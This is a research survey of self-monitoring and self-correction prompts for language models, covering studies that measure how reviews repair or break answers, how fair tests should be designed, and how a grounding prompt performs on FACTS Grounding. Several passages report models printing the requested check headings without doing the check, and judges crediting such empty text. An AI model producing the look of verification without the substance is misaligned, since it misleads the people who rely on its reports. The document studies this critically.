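# Self-monitoring prompts: whether asking a language model to check its own claims reduces errors, and which models can follow the request

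## What a self-monitoring prompt is and how its effect is measured

A self-monitoring prompt is an instruction that tells a large language model to check its own claims or reasoning, without giving it the right answer. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write answers to requests, and it can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Developers add checking instructions to try to catch some of the false sentences before a reader sees them. The instruction may be one line ("check each step carefully") or a page of numbered stages. Adding it is easy because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Studies disagree about whether it works, even in the familiar case where a model reviews an answer it has already given.

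*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) prints two answers by one small model to the same question. A parent asks which co-sleeper (a cot that stands against the parents' bed) is best for a new baby, and the model must answer only from a magazine's review of ten such cots. Without a checking instruction, the model said the best one would be the Chicco Next2Me Magic and gave its weight, its price and the shops that stock it, although the review names no overall winner. With the instruction, it first wrote a short analysis noting that the review does not single out one product, then told the parent that the choice depends on what they need. Three AI judges failed the first answer and passed the second. The developers picked this one pair of answers, from a model they had trained to follow the instruction, so it illustrates the idea but does not measure the instruction's effect.

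### Where the check goes

In the cot example, Yaron and colleagues have the model check before it answers, by writing a section headed "Analysis" and then one headed "Response". In the analysis, the model should recall what it already believes about the subject, compare that with the document, and follow the document wherever the two conflict. The extra writing adds roughly 3–5% to the text the model processes.

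A model can also check its work as it goes. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had models solve maths problems in numbered steps and, after each step, write one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was right. If these percentages track correctness, a sudden drop should be a reason for the model, or a program supervising it, to go back.

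A model can also check its answer after finishing it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used two versions of this method in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* In the shorter version, the model answers, then sees the question and its answer again and writes a revised response. In the longer one, it also writes a critique before revising. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback, such as test results, search results or a person's verdict. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, distinguish correction after the answer is finished from correction during generation, and note that the first suits more types of task.

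The placement of the check affects what a researcher can measure. If the model reviews its answer, the researcher can compare the answers from before and after the review. If the model writes an analysis before answering, there is only one answer, so the researcher needs a separate run without the instruction, and some of the difference between the runs may be due to chance. If the model reports at each step, the report comes after any mistake in that step but before the model has built the rest of the solution on it.

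### What a check needs in order to work

Protocol compliance means that the model carries out the steps in the prompt. Without it, there is no check to evaluate, and printing the right headings does not prove it. In *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, Yin (2026) gave a seven-step checking protocol to models of several sizes. The four larger models printed requested headings in all 60 responses to problems they had enough information to judge, but only one of those responses contained a diagnostic check that met the study's criterion.

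A model that carries out the check still has to detect the error and then repair it by giving a correct answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested detection and repair separately on school maths problems, using older models. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as incorrect (82%), but reached the right answer in only 45 of the 168 (27%) when Li asked it to verify and correct its work. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as incorrect (10%), but corrected 43 (29%). It probably repaired more errors than it detected because a request for correction makes a model work the problem again, and a fresh attempt sometimes comes out right whether or not the model has detected the old mistake. Li's detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so they leave out false alarms, and a model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%.

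Detection and repair may in turn depend on what the model knows. The error analysis in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) explains that if a detector flags a chemistry claim without supplying a reference value, the model has to try again from memory, and its chance of correcting an obscure fact it never learned is close to zero. Detection can then improve with no gain in accuracy. Other tasks require less knowledge. The review contained everything the model needed to know about the cots, and the model only had to drop a claim to fix the error. A maths question supplies the numbers, though the model must still know the method. Theron studied only problems that a given model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so that a failure to recover could not just mean that the model was unable to solve the problem.

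Training affects how a model responds to a self-monitoring prompt. A language model first learns to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, after which it tends to treat "check your answer" as a request to follow rather than text to continue. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which is any further training of an existing model on selected examples. What fine-tuning teaches depends on those examples. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary fine-tuning, on questions with their correct answers, with fine-tuning that also showed the model a first answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and taught it to produce the correct final one. Models trained with first answers became better both at keeping right answers and at correcting wrong ones.

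### Counting gains and losses

A review can do harm as well as good, because a model that looks again at a right answer may change it to a wrong one (overcorrection). Simple bookkeeping captures both effects. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, and a fraction r of them become right. The right answers make up p, and a fraction b of them become wrong. So:

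change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb

Reitich (2026) states the identity in this form in *Correction and Corruption*, and Yang and colleagues published an equivalent one in 2024. The identity holds exactly for any set of answers scored before and after a review, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how models work.

Suppose a review corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right answers wrong. If the model got 80 of 100 answers right, the review corrects 6 of the 20 wrong answers and makes 4 of the 80 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 2. If the model got 90 right, the review corrects 3 of the 10 wrong answers but makes 4.5 of the 90 right ones wrong on average, for a net loss of 1.5.

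| Right at first, of 100 | Repaired (r = 30%) | Broken (b = 5%) | Net change | Highest b that avoids a loss at r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 2.5 | +12.5 | 30% |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 7.5% |
| 90 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3.3% |
| 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | −3.25 | 1.6% |

With these rates, a review starts to lower accuracy when about 86 in 100 of the original answers are right. More generally, a review raises accuracy only if r is greater than b multiplied by p/(1 − p). Reitich points out that this multiplier grows quickly, from 3 when 75% of answers are right to 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a review that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

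Two results in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show the same arithmetic in real data. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), reviewed its answers to 1,319 school maths problems. It repaired 35% of its wrong answers and broke 19% of its right ones. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reviewed its answers to 3,270 yes/no reading questions. It also repaired 35% of its wrong answers but broke only 5% of its right ones. Although the larger model had the better rates, its accuracy fell by 1.1 points while the smaller model's rose by 25.5, because the smaller model had started with 17% of its answers right and the larger one with 89%.

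A more accurate model therefore needs a check that more reliably leaves right answers alone. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) splits each rate into two factors. The repair rate r is the chance that the model revises a wrong answer, multiplied by the chance that the revision fixes it. The breakage rate b is the chance that the model revises a right answer, multiplied by the chance that the revision spoils it. An r of 30% could mean that the model revises 60% of its wrong answers and fixes half of those. A b of 5% could mean that it revises 10% of its right answers and spoils half of those. If the model with 90 right answers revised only 4% of them instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, it would gain 1.2 points instead of losing 1.5.

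Rewording a review prompt seems a poor way to get a model to correct its wrong answers without spoiling its right ones. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B-Instruct three kinds of review prompt and averaged the results over three tests. When they asked the question again, the model corrected 29% of its wrong answers and changed 9% of its right answers to wrong ones. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered these rates to 15% and 4%, and one that urged the model to find faults raised them to 49% and 32%. The wording changed how often the model revised its answers but did little to improve how well it identified the wrong ones.

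The worked example also uses the same r and b for both models, which is a simplification because the errors that remain in a strong model's answers may be harder to correct. In Li's experiment, the most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected 17% of its errors, while the two weaker models corrected 27% and 29%. However, DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, too few to establish that stronger models correct a smaller share.

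### What a fair test needs

Self-monitoring prompts often change scores by a few percentage points, but several other factors, including the choice of questions, can change them by as much. Humains-Junior's accuracy dropped by 10 points on questions 151 to 200 of a single test. Researchers therefore need to test the checking prompt and the plain prompt on the same questions. If they used a different batch for each prompt, they could find a large effect that came entirely from the batches.

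They also need the same judge. Yaron and colleagues had three AI models grade 500 answers each from GPT-4o and Humains-Junior. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 88% of GPT-4o's answers and 75% of Humains-Junior's, while GPT-4o passed 69% of its own and 78% of Humains-Junior's. AI judges can also give credit to text that only looks like a check. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, studied a prompt that tells a model to attack its own code as a scientist would attack a hypothesis. An AI judge gave 10 of 20 points for substance to a text that contained only the method's labels. This is a risk when the prompt being tested makes a model print headings such as "Audit".

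Automatic scoring can mistake a more readable answer for a corrected one. A scoring program looks for the final answer in the model's text and marks the response wrong if it cannot find one. If the model runs out of space the first time and states its answer clearly the second time, the review seems to have corrected an error when it has only made the answer readable. Chen and colleagues separated these cases and found that, where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability moved the scores more than changes between readable answers did. A similar problem may explain the 25.5-point gain in Zhang's study. Its starting score of 17% is strikingly low, given that Yang and colleagues measured 71% on the same kind of problem for an earlier Llama model of the same size. Kamoi and colleagues object to weak starting points because, unless the first answer was the best the model could reasonably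 give, a better second answer does not show that the model can improve its own work.

The comparison prompt matters too, since almost any added structure can change what a model writes. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan tested the self-criticism prompt on a model of 0.5 billion parameters, with eight attempts at each of 164 programming problems. The model solved 35% of them with no added prompt and 57% with the full prompt. The method's headings alone, with no procedure beneath them, also gave 57%, and general programming advice of the same length gave 54%. The full prompt's advantage over the advice was a little over 2 points and could easily have been chance, so it would be a mistake to credit self-criticism with the whole 22-point gain over no added prompt.

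In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a later study, İşcan found the same pattern with feedback on real errors. Small models solved 10 of 40 hard programming tasks when given information about error patterns, and 12 when given a prompt of the same form with the useful content removed. Both conditions allowed four attempts per task. Matching the number of attempts matters for reviews too, because a review is a second attempt and can succeed by luck. The effect also appeared outside programming. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a study of a small French language model, vocabulary notes placed before English test questions raised scores by 2.3 points, while random, unrelated notes raised them by 2.6.

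The comparison prompt must not contain a request to check, because the experiment would then compare one checking prompt with another. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), an experiment on how conversational cues affect a model's answers, the words "verify independently" made models less likely on average to choose the answer the conversation suggested. But the same words nearly doubled the additional effect of stating that answer assertively, from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points.

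Finally, a fair test counts the right answers that the review made wrong. Reitich re-examined published results in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its work. Those totals could mean that the review broke 8 right answers and repaired none, or that it broke 17 and repaired all 9 of the wrong ones. Small net changes are just as ambiguous. In Zhang's records, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right maths answers both before and after its review, because the procedure had kept the first answer to 1,301 of the 1,319 questions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a similarly small change, from 1,220 to 1,216, but it had repaired 27 answers and broken 31.

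## Reviewing a finished answer: five models on seven tests

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each criticise and rewrite its own answers up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, and judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to the originals 75% of the time. On maths, however, accuracy rose by 0.2 points at most, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on reasoning questions with no outside feedback and found that review mostly lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell by 6.5 points over two reviews. The accuracy of Llama-2, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 62% to 43.5% after one review and 36.5% after two.

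Some of the earlier gains had depended on help that a real user would not have. Kamoi and colleagues found studies in which the program used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so a review could never make a right answer wrong. They also found comparisons that gave the model a poor first prompt and a good second one. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the first prompt on a Self-Refine task in which the model writes a passage containing 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not clearly ask for all the words, and in a rerun with GPT-3.5 the review raised coverage from 53% to 61%. When the first prompt stated this requirement, the first attempt covered 82% and the review lowered coverage to 75%. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) found that even GPT-4 and Claude 3 caught only a small share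 of the mistakes in model-written answers. The survey concluded that nobody had shown prompted self-correction working on general tasks, though it could work where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. All of these results are for models released between 2022 and early 2024.

### How the newer models reviewed their answers

For their June 2026 study, Stav and colleagues chose tasks where a second look might help. They tested two models with openly published weights, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large 2512, along with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a fifth entry they call Gemini Pro. That entry combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the experiments, so the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman.

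Boolean satisfiability has the easiest answers to check of the seven tests. The model gets a list of clauses, such as "x14 or x19", and must set every variable to true or false so that each clause holds. One example problem has 19 variables and 40 clauses. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list of clauses. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of 23 tasks that range from logic puzzles to film recommendations, and the team scored its short-answer and multiple-choice questions separately. They also took 200 multiple-choice questions without images from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The remaining tests are the word games Wordle, Hangman and a cut-down Codenames.

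For satisfiability and the word games, the team used the two-step prompt, an instruction to check the answer and then keep or replace it. In Wordle and Hangman, the team presented the proposed guess as another player's. For BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Humanity's Last Exam, the team used the three-step prompt, which adds a written critique.

The critic's instructions differed between those two tests. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the prompt described the model as "a strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic" but told it not to assume that the answer was either right or wrong. It could flag an error only if it could identify a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, and otherwise had to write "No errors found." On Humanity's Last Exam, the prompt asked for logical flaws, calculation errors and incorrect assumptions, but gave no wording to use if the solution was sound. This difference could affect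 the results, because Yang and colleagues had found that prompts urging a model to find faults make it change more right answers to wrong ones.

### Large gains on satisfiability, mixed results elsewhere

The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after review on the four tests that have right answers.

| Model | Satisfiability | Extra Hard, short answer | Extra Hard, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
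|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

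Every model improved on satisfiability, and the four that had much room to improve gained between 14 and 30 points. Gemini Pro gained only 1 to 3 points on each of these tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, its percentages correspond to two more right answers out of 161. (The team left out questions for which a model returned nothing.)

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 pairings of model and test, counting the word games. Stav and colleagues mark 19 of those rises as statistically significant. Two of the 19, Haiku's on the short-answer questions and DeepSeek's on Humanity's Last Exam, would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that review lowers scores.

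The word games showed a few clear gains and many small ones. DeepSeek's Hangman score rose from 42.5% to 51.7%. Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.09 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means guessing the word on the first try. Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, but the model changed none of its guesses during its reviews, so the fall must come from ordinary variation between runs. Other small changes in the games could have the same cause.

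### What the reviews repaired and broke

Stav and colleagues also report the shares of all questions on which each review repaired or broke the answer. The table converts these shares into repair and break rates, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Test and model | Repaired, of those wrong at first | Broken, of those right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 of 57 (74%) | 0 of 177 (0%) |
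| Satisfiability, Mistral Large | 76 of 153 (50%) | 5 of 81 (6%) |
| Extra Hard multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51 of 260 (20%) | 53 of 140 (38%) |
| Extra Hard multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 15 of 60 (25%) | 11 of 315 (3%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 of 178 (12%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 of 106 (16%) | 15 of 55 (27%) |

On satisfiability problems, a model that checks its answer against each clause will find that a right answer passes, so it has no reason to change it. Haiku corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. It had no such test for multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. There, it changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score barely moved.

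On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku kept only 5 of its 22 right answers, yet its score rose. Its second answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% of the time when the first had been wrong. That modest difference looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Mistral and DeepSeek each lost 63% of their right answers on this test and also finished with higher scores. When only about 10% of a model's first answers are right, a review can lose most of them and still raise the score by fixing a small share of the wrong ones.

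Gemini Pro gained little on both tests, but for different reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reviewed well, repairing a quarter of its errors and breaking few right answers, but it had only 60 errors to work on. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro had plenty of errors but reviewed badly. At first, 65.84% of its answers were wrong and 34.16% were right. It repaired 10.56% of all the answers, which is 16% of the wrong ones, and broke 9.32%, which is 27% of the right ones. At those rates, a review raises accuracy if fewer than 37% of the first answers are right and lowers it if more are. Gemini 2.5 Pro started only slightly below that threshold, at 34%.

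### Which tasks rewarded a second look

Stav and colleagues compared the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard to find out what kind of task gains from review. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored each task from 1 to 100 for how easily someone could verify an answer without outside information, and separately for how much reasoning the task needed. The rank correlation with the average gain over the five models was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning intensity, where 1 means that two rankings agree exactly and about 0 means that they are unrelated. Film recommendation, which scored near the bottom on both, lost 4.3 points from review. The models' starting accuracy on a task had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so lower starting scores are unlikely to explain why verifiable tasks gained more.

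Verifiability scores only roughly predict how much any one task gains. Zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle, gained the most (16.2 points) with a verifiability score of only 36, while the task with the highest score, 83, gained 3.1 points. Each task had only about 40 questions, so one question changes a single model's score by about 2.5 points. The correlation between verifiability and gain also varied by model, from 0.68 for Haiku to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had fewer errors to fix.

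A model can also do a poor job of verifying answers that are easy to check. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) includes results for Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. On its second attempt at correction, GPT-4o, an older model, repaired 10.2% of the puzzles and broke 14.3%. The newer o3-mini repaired 8.2% and broke 5.1%. GPT-4o could do this arithmetic, so its losses suggest that it did not reliably carry out the check or did not act on the result.

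Codenames has no right answer to check against. The model gives a one-word clue that should lead a second player to three target words and away from three decoys. Each target the player picks adds 1 to the score, and each decoy subtracts 1. Although the review prompt told the model to accept a good clue unchanged, Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a revision rate this high as a warning that the prompt needs adjusting. That seems sensible, but frequent revision cannot fully explain the loss, because Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and DeepSeek 77%, and both improved slightly. Replacing a clue lowers the score only when the new one is worse, so the quality of Haiku's replacements must have been part of the problem.

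### How much of the gain comes from reviewing

Stav and colleagues conclude that self-correction is useful for some tasks but unreliable as a general method, with especially consistent gains where answers are easy to verify. Their data support the claim about satisfiability well. Scores rose in 31 of 35 cases, but this doesn't reliably show how often review helps on other tasks, because the team chose tasks that seemed promising.

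The results were less favourable in Zhang's September 2026 study of 29 open models. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), for 10 of 28 on school maths, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, where the model judges whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Zhang also tried five review prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. High starting scores may partly explain the BoolQ results, because they leave more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones. The procedure also varied between models, and Zhang could check the totals against individual answers for only two of the 82 pairings of model and test. The counts are therefore stronger evidence that review often lowers accuracy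 than of exactly how often it does.

Even the satisfiability result has limited practical use, because a few lines of code can check a proposed solution exactly and a developer doesn't need the model's own review. The result is more useful for showing that a model can review well when the check is simple and decisive.

On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, part of the gain may come from the wording of the first prompt. For the short-answer questions, it described the model as "a precise short-answer engine" and asked for the exact string or number. The final prompt, after the critique, said that the model "may think step by step". Writing out the working often improves an answer by itself, so the model may have gained from permission to reason rather than from its critique. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in Self-Refine. This would also explain why tasks that need more reasoning gained more,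 and why Gemini Pro, which reasons before answering anyway, gained so little. Stav and colleagues did check that the review prompts added no new information about the task, but the first and final prompts still differed in how much working they encouraged. On Humanity's Last Exam, both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the gains ranged from 1 to 7 points.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a basic prompt, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and a review procedure called Self-Refine. On school maths, accuracy averaged over several models was 86.5% with the basic prompt, 92.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and 91.7% with Self-Refine, so the review had no advantage over asking for the working. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Self-Refine did better, reaching 81.8%, compared with 75.1% for the basic prompt and 72.6% for step-by-step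 reasoning.

### Spending the same effort on more attempts

The three-step review prompt also calls the model three times instead of once. A developer could use those calls for something simpler, such as asking the question three times and keeping the most common answer. Stav and colleagues did not compare the two, and they list repeated sampling among the methods they left for future work.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared Self-Refine and other methods with majority voting when each generated the same amount of text, including critiques, though only on maths and with small models. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each answered 150 questions from each of two tests. Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and rewriting, scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below voting in all six combinations of model and test. In three of the six, the difference remained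 significant after a correction for the number of methods tested. In five of the six, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as one ordinary attempt, although the model wrote about five or six times as much text.

Mirzaei then separated the model's judgement from its ability to produce solutions. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and either the model picked the best one or a program picked the most common answer (voting). Both methods used the same solutions, so only the method of choosing could affect the score. Voting beat the model's choice by 5 to 17 points at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it was ahead by 2 points or less, which could be chance. The smallest model picked whichever solution came first about three quarters of the time. Judgement of this kind seems to improve with size, so the much larger models in the study by Stav and colleagues may not lose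 to voting by the same margin, though nobody has shown that they would beat it.

Small models may still benefit from writing a critique. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique to a refinement procedure raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 maths problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score rose from zero to 6.7%, or two problems out of 30. These results support including a critique when refining, but they don't show whether using the same computation for extra attempts and a vote would help more.

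Voting also doesn't suit every task. Two different Codenames clues can be equally good, and a satisfiability problem may have many solutions, so there may be no majority answer. A fair test for satisfiability would compare self-review with generating several solutions and using a program to keep one that passes. For Codenames, a developer would need another way to choose between clues, and asking the model to choose may be the easiest.

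### Reviews by reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer, often with checks and backtracking, so they may already have caught the errors that a review would find. Stav and colleagues offer this as one explanation for Gemini Pro's small gains. Their other explanation is that it had few errors left to correct on most tests.

Tie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, reporting that extra review took a lot of time and gave reasoning models only marginal gains. But their results varied by model. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting scores on most tests, while QwQ-32B improved considerably on most of them. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low, which makes any later improvement hard to interpret. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the average for all the models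 was 18.6% before review, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Several reasoning models in Zhang's records gained a good deal from review. On school maths, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 48% of its wrong answers and changed 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a gain of 6.5 points. On Corr2Cause, the 7-billion-parameter version gained 11.2 points and Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 7.3. But on BoolQ, two other DeepSeek-R1-Distill models lost 1.8 and 0.2 points of accuracy.

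These gains may partly come from models finishing reasoning that was cut off the first time, rather than from noticing mistakes. In the school maths run for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the program stopped the model's reasoning after 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and 650 of its 1,319 first attempts were cut off this way. If the other reasoning models had similar limits, giving them enough room on the first attempt could shrink their gains.

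*Beyond Output Critique* tested Self-Refine with OpenAI's o3-mini on harder material. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model's second attempt at correction repaired one answer and broke none. On the 2025 competition, it repaired two and broke two. On a word-sorting task, it repaired 8.75% of the answers and broke 10%. The AIME changes are too small for a test of 30 problems to distinguish a modest benefit from none, and the word-sorting result shows that a reasoning model can still replace right answers with wrong ones.

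## Checking an answer against a document: one prompt on frontier and small models

Reviews worked best on satisfiability problems because a model could test its answer against a list of clauses. A supplied document allows a similar test for ordinary questions, because the model can compare each claim with the text without already knowing the subject. Researchers call it grounding when a model makes only claims that the document supports.

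In October 2025, Yaron and colleagues tested a self-monitoring prompt designed to improve grounding. They concluded that most frontier models can follow it without extra training, but small models need that training first. They work at Humains, a company whose commercial AI agents use the same method, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

### The FACTS Grounding test

The questions came from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 examples (860 of them public) that Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Google introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. Each example gives the model a document (2,500 tokens on average and 32,000 at most), an instruction to rely only on that document, and a request that needs a fairly long answer. In one example, the user asks how window-cleaning robots work and what they mean for the people who do that job now. The example writers avoided requests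 that call for expert knowledge, maths or complex reasoning, so a model should seldom fail because the subject is too hard.

Three AI judges, originally Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grade each answer. They first decide whether the answer addresses the request, because a model could otherwise avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The benchmark disqualifies such an answer only if all three judges reject it, so the rule excludes only the least informative answers.

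Each judge then passes the answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so a single unsupported claim fails a long answer that is otherwise right. A model's score is its average pass rate over the three judges, so an answer that two judges pass scores two thirds of a point.

The judges make many mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues compared their verdicts with human ratings of about 400 answers. Depending on the judge, the judges passed between 32% and 56% of the answers that people rated ungrounded, and failed between 5% and 17% of the grounded ones. A higher score can therefore mean that a model made fewer unsupported claims, or that it wrote them in a way the judges were more likely to accept.

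### What the Exoskeleton prompt tells a model to do

Yaron and colleagues call their prompt "Exoskeleton Reasoning". Before responding, the model must write an analysis in which it names any mismatch between the question and the document, or states that there is none. In its response, the model may use only the document, even where the document seems wrong, and should answer only the parts of the question that the document covers. It should also write in plain text without bullet points.

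The full version includes three worked examples. In the first, the document gives London as the capital of France. The model notes in its analysis that this conflicts with its background knowledge, then responds, "The capital of France is London." In the second, a user asks for Germany's population and GDP, but the document gives only the population, so the model provides that and says the GDP is missing. In the third, a user asks why a study found that coffee causes cancer. The document reports no such link, and the model corrects the question.

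The London answer is correct under FACTS Grounding, which measures whether an answer matches the document, not whether it is true. Outside the benchmark, a model that answers this way would repeat a document's errors to the reader. Yaron and colleagues warn about this and recommend the standard prompt only where someone has verified the documents. They also suggest adding an exception for dangerous errors in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

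In the co-sleeper example, the analysis identified the parent's mistaken assumption that the review names a best cot. The answer written without the prompt called one cot the best, which was enough to fail it even if the weight and price it gave were correct. But the answer that passed lists features to think about and doesn't name any of the ten cots. A parent would probably get more from an answer that said there was no overall winner and then compared a few models, but the benchmark would give that answer the same mark as the one that passed.

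GPT-4o made a similar mistake without the prompt. A user asked how to get permanent residency in Spain with no significant commitment of time or money, and GPT-4o listed routes that require five years of legal residence. Yaron and colleagues report that all its facts were correct, but the Claude judge failed the answer for ignoring the user's condition. A model that first compared the question with the document might have replied that the document describes no such route.

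### Results for models without extra training

The table shows how six models scored with and without the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged these runs.

| Model | Questions | Worked examples in the prompt | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 3 | 73.5% | 85.3% | +11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 1 | 88.3% | 93.3% | +5.0 |
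| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 3 | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | not stated | 74.3% | 74.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 1 | 67.3% | 62.3% | −5.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 500 | 1 | 55.0% | 58.5% | +3.5 |

Yaron and colleagues class the first four as frontier models, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and OpenAI had released GPT-5 two months before the study. GPT-4o-mini is a cheaper OpenAI model, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters. A fine-tuned version of Phi-3.5-mini did much better with the prompt, so the team attributes the small models' poor results to a failure to carry out the steps.

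The scores fit that account only loosely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing, while Phi-3.5-mini gained more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yaron and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.7 is worse at following instructions than its predecessor, citing its lower place on the FACTS leaderboard. But a model can rank lower on grounding for other reasons. They don't report how often each model wrote the analysis, or how often it found a real mismatch. They inferred how well the models followed the protocol from the scores, then used that to explain the same scores.

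### How much of this could be chance

With only 100 questions, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change a score by several points. Yaron and colleagues don't publish an error margin for the changes at that sample size, but a rough one follows from another of their figures. (The estimate is not theirs.) When they compared GPT-4o with the fine-tuned Phi model on the same 500 questions, the difference had a standard error of 2.0 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so for 100 questions:

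2.0 × √(500 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.5 points

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or roughly 9 points either way. One might expect a smaller margin for a single model tested with and without a prompt, since its two sets of answers should be more alike. The result for Phi-3.5-mini suggests otherwise. A change of 3.5 points with a p-value of 0.08 also implies a standard error of about 2.0 points at 500 questions. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompt had no effect.)

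Only GPT-4o's gain is clearly larger than the margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores should vary less because they are closer to 100%, but its margin is still about 6 points, and it gained 5. The changes for both Claude models and GPT-4o-mini could easily be due to chance.

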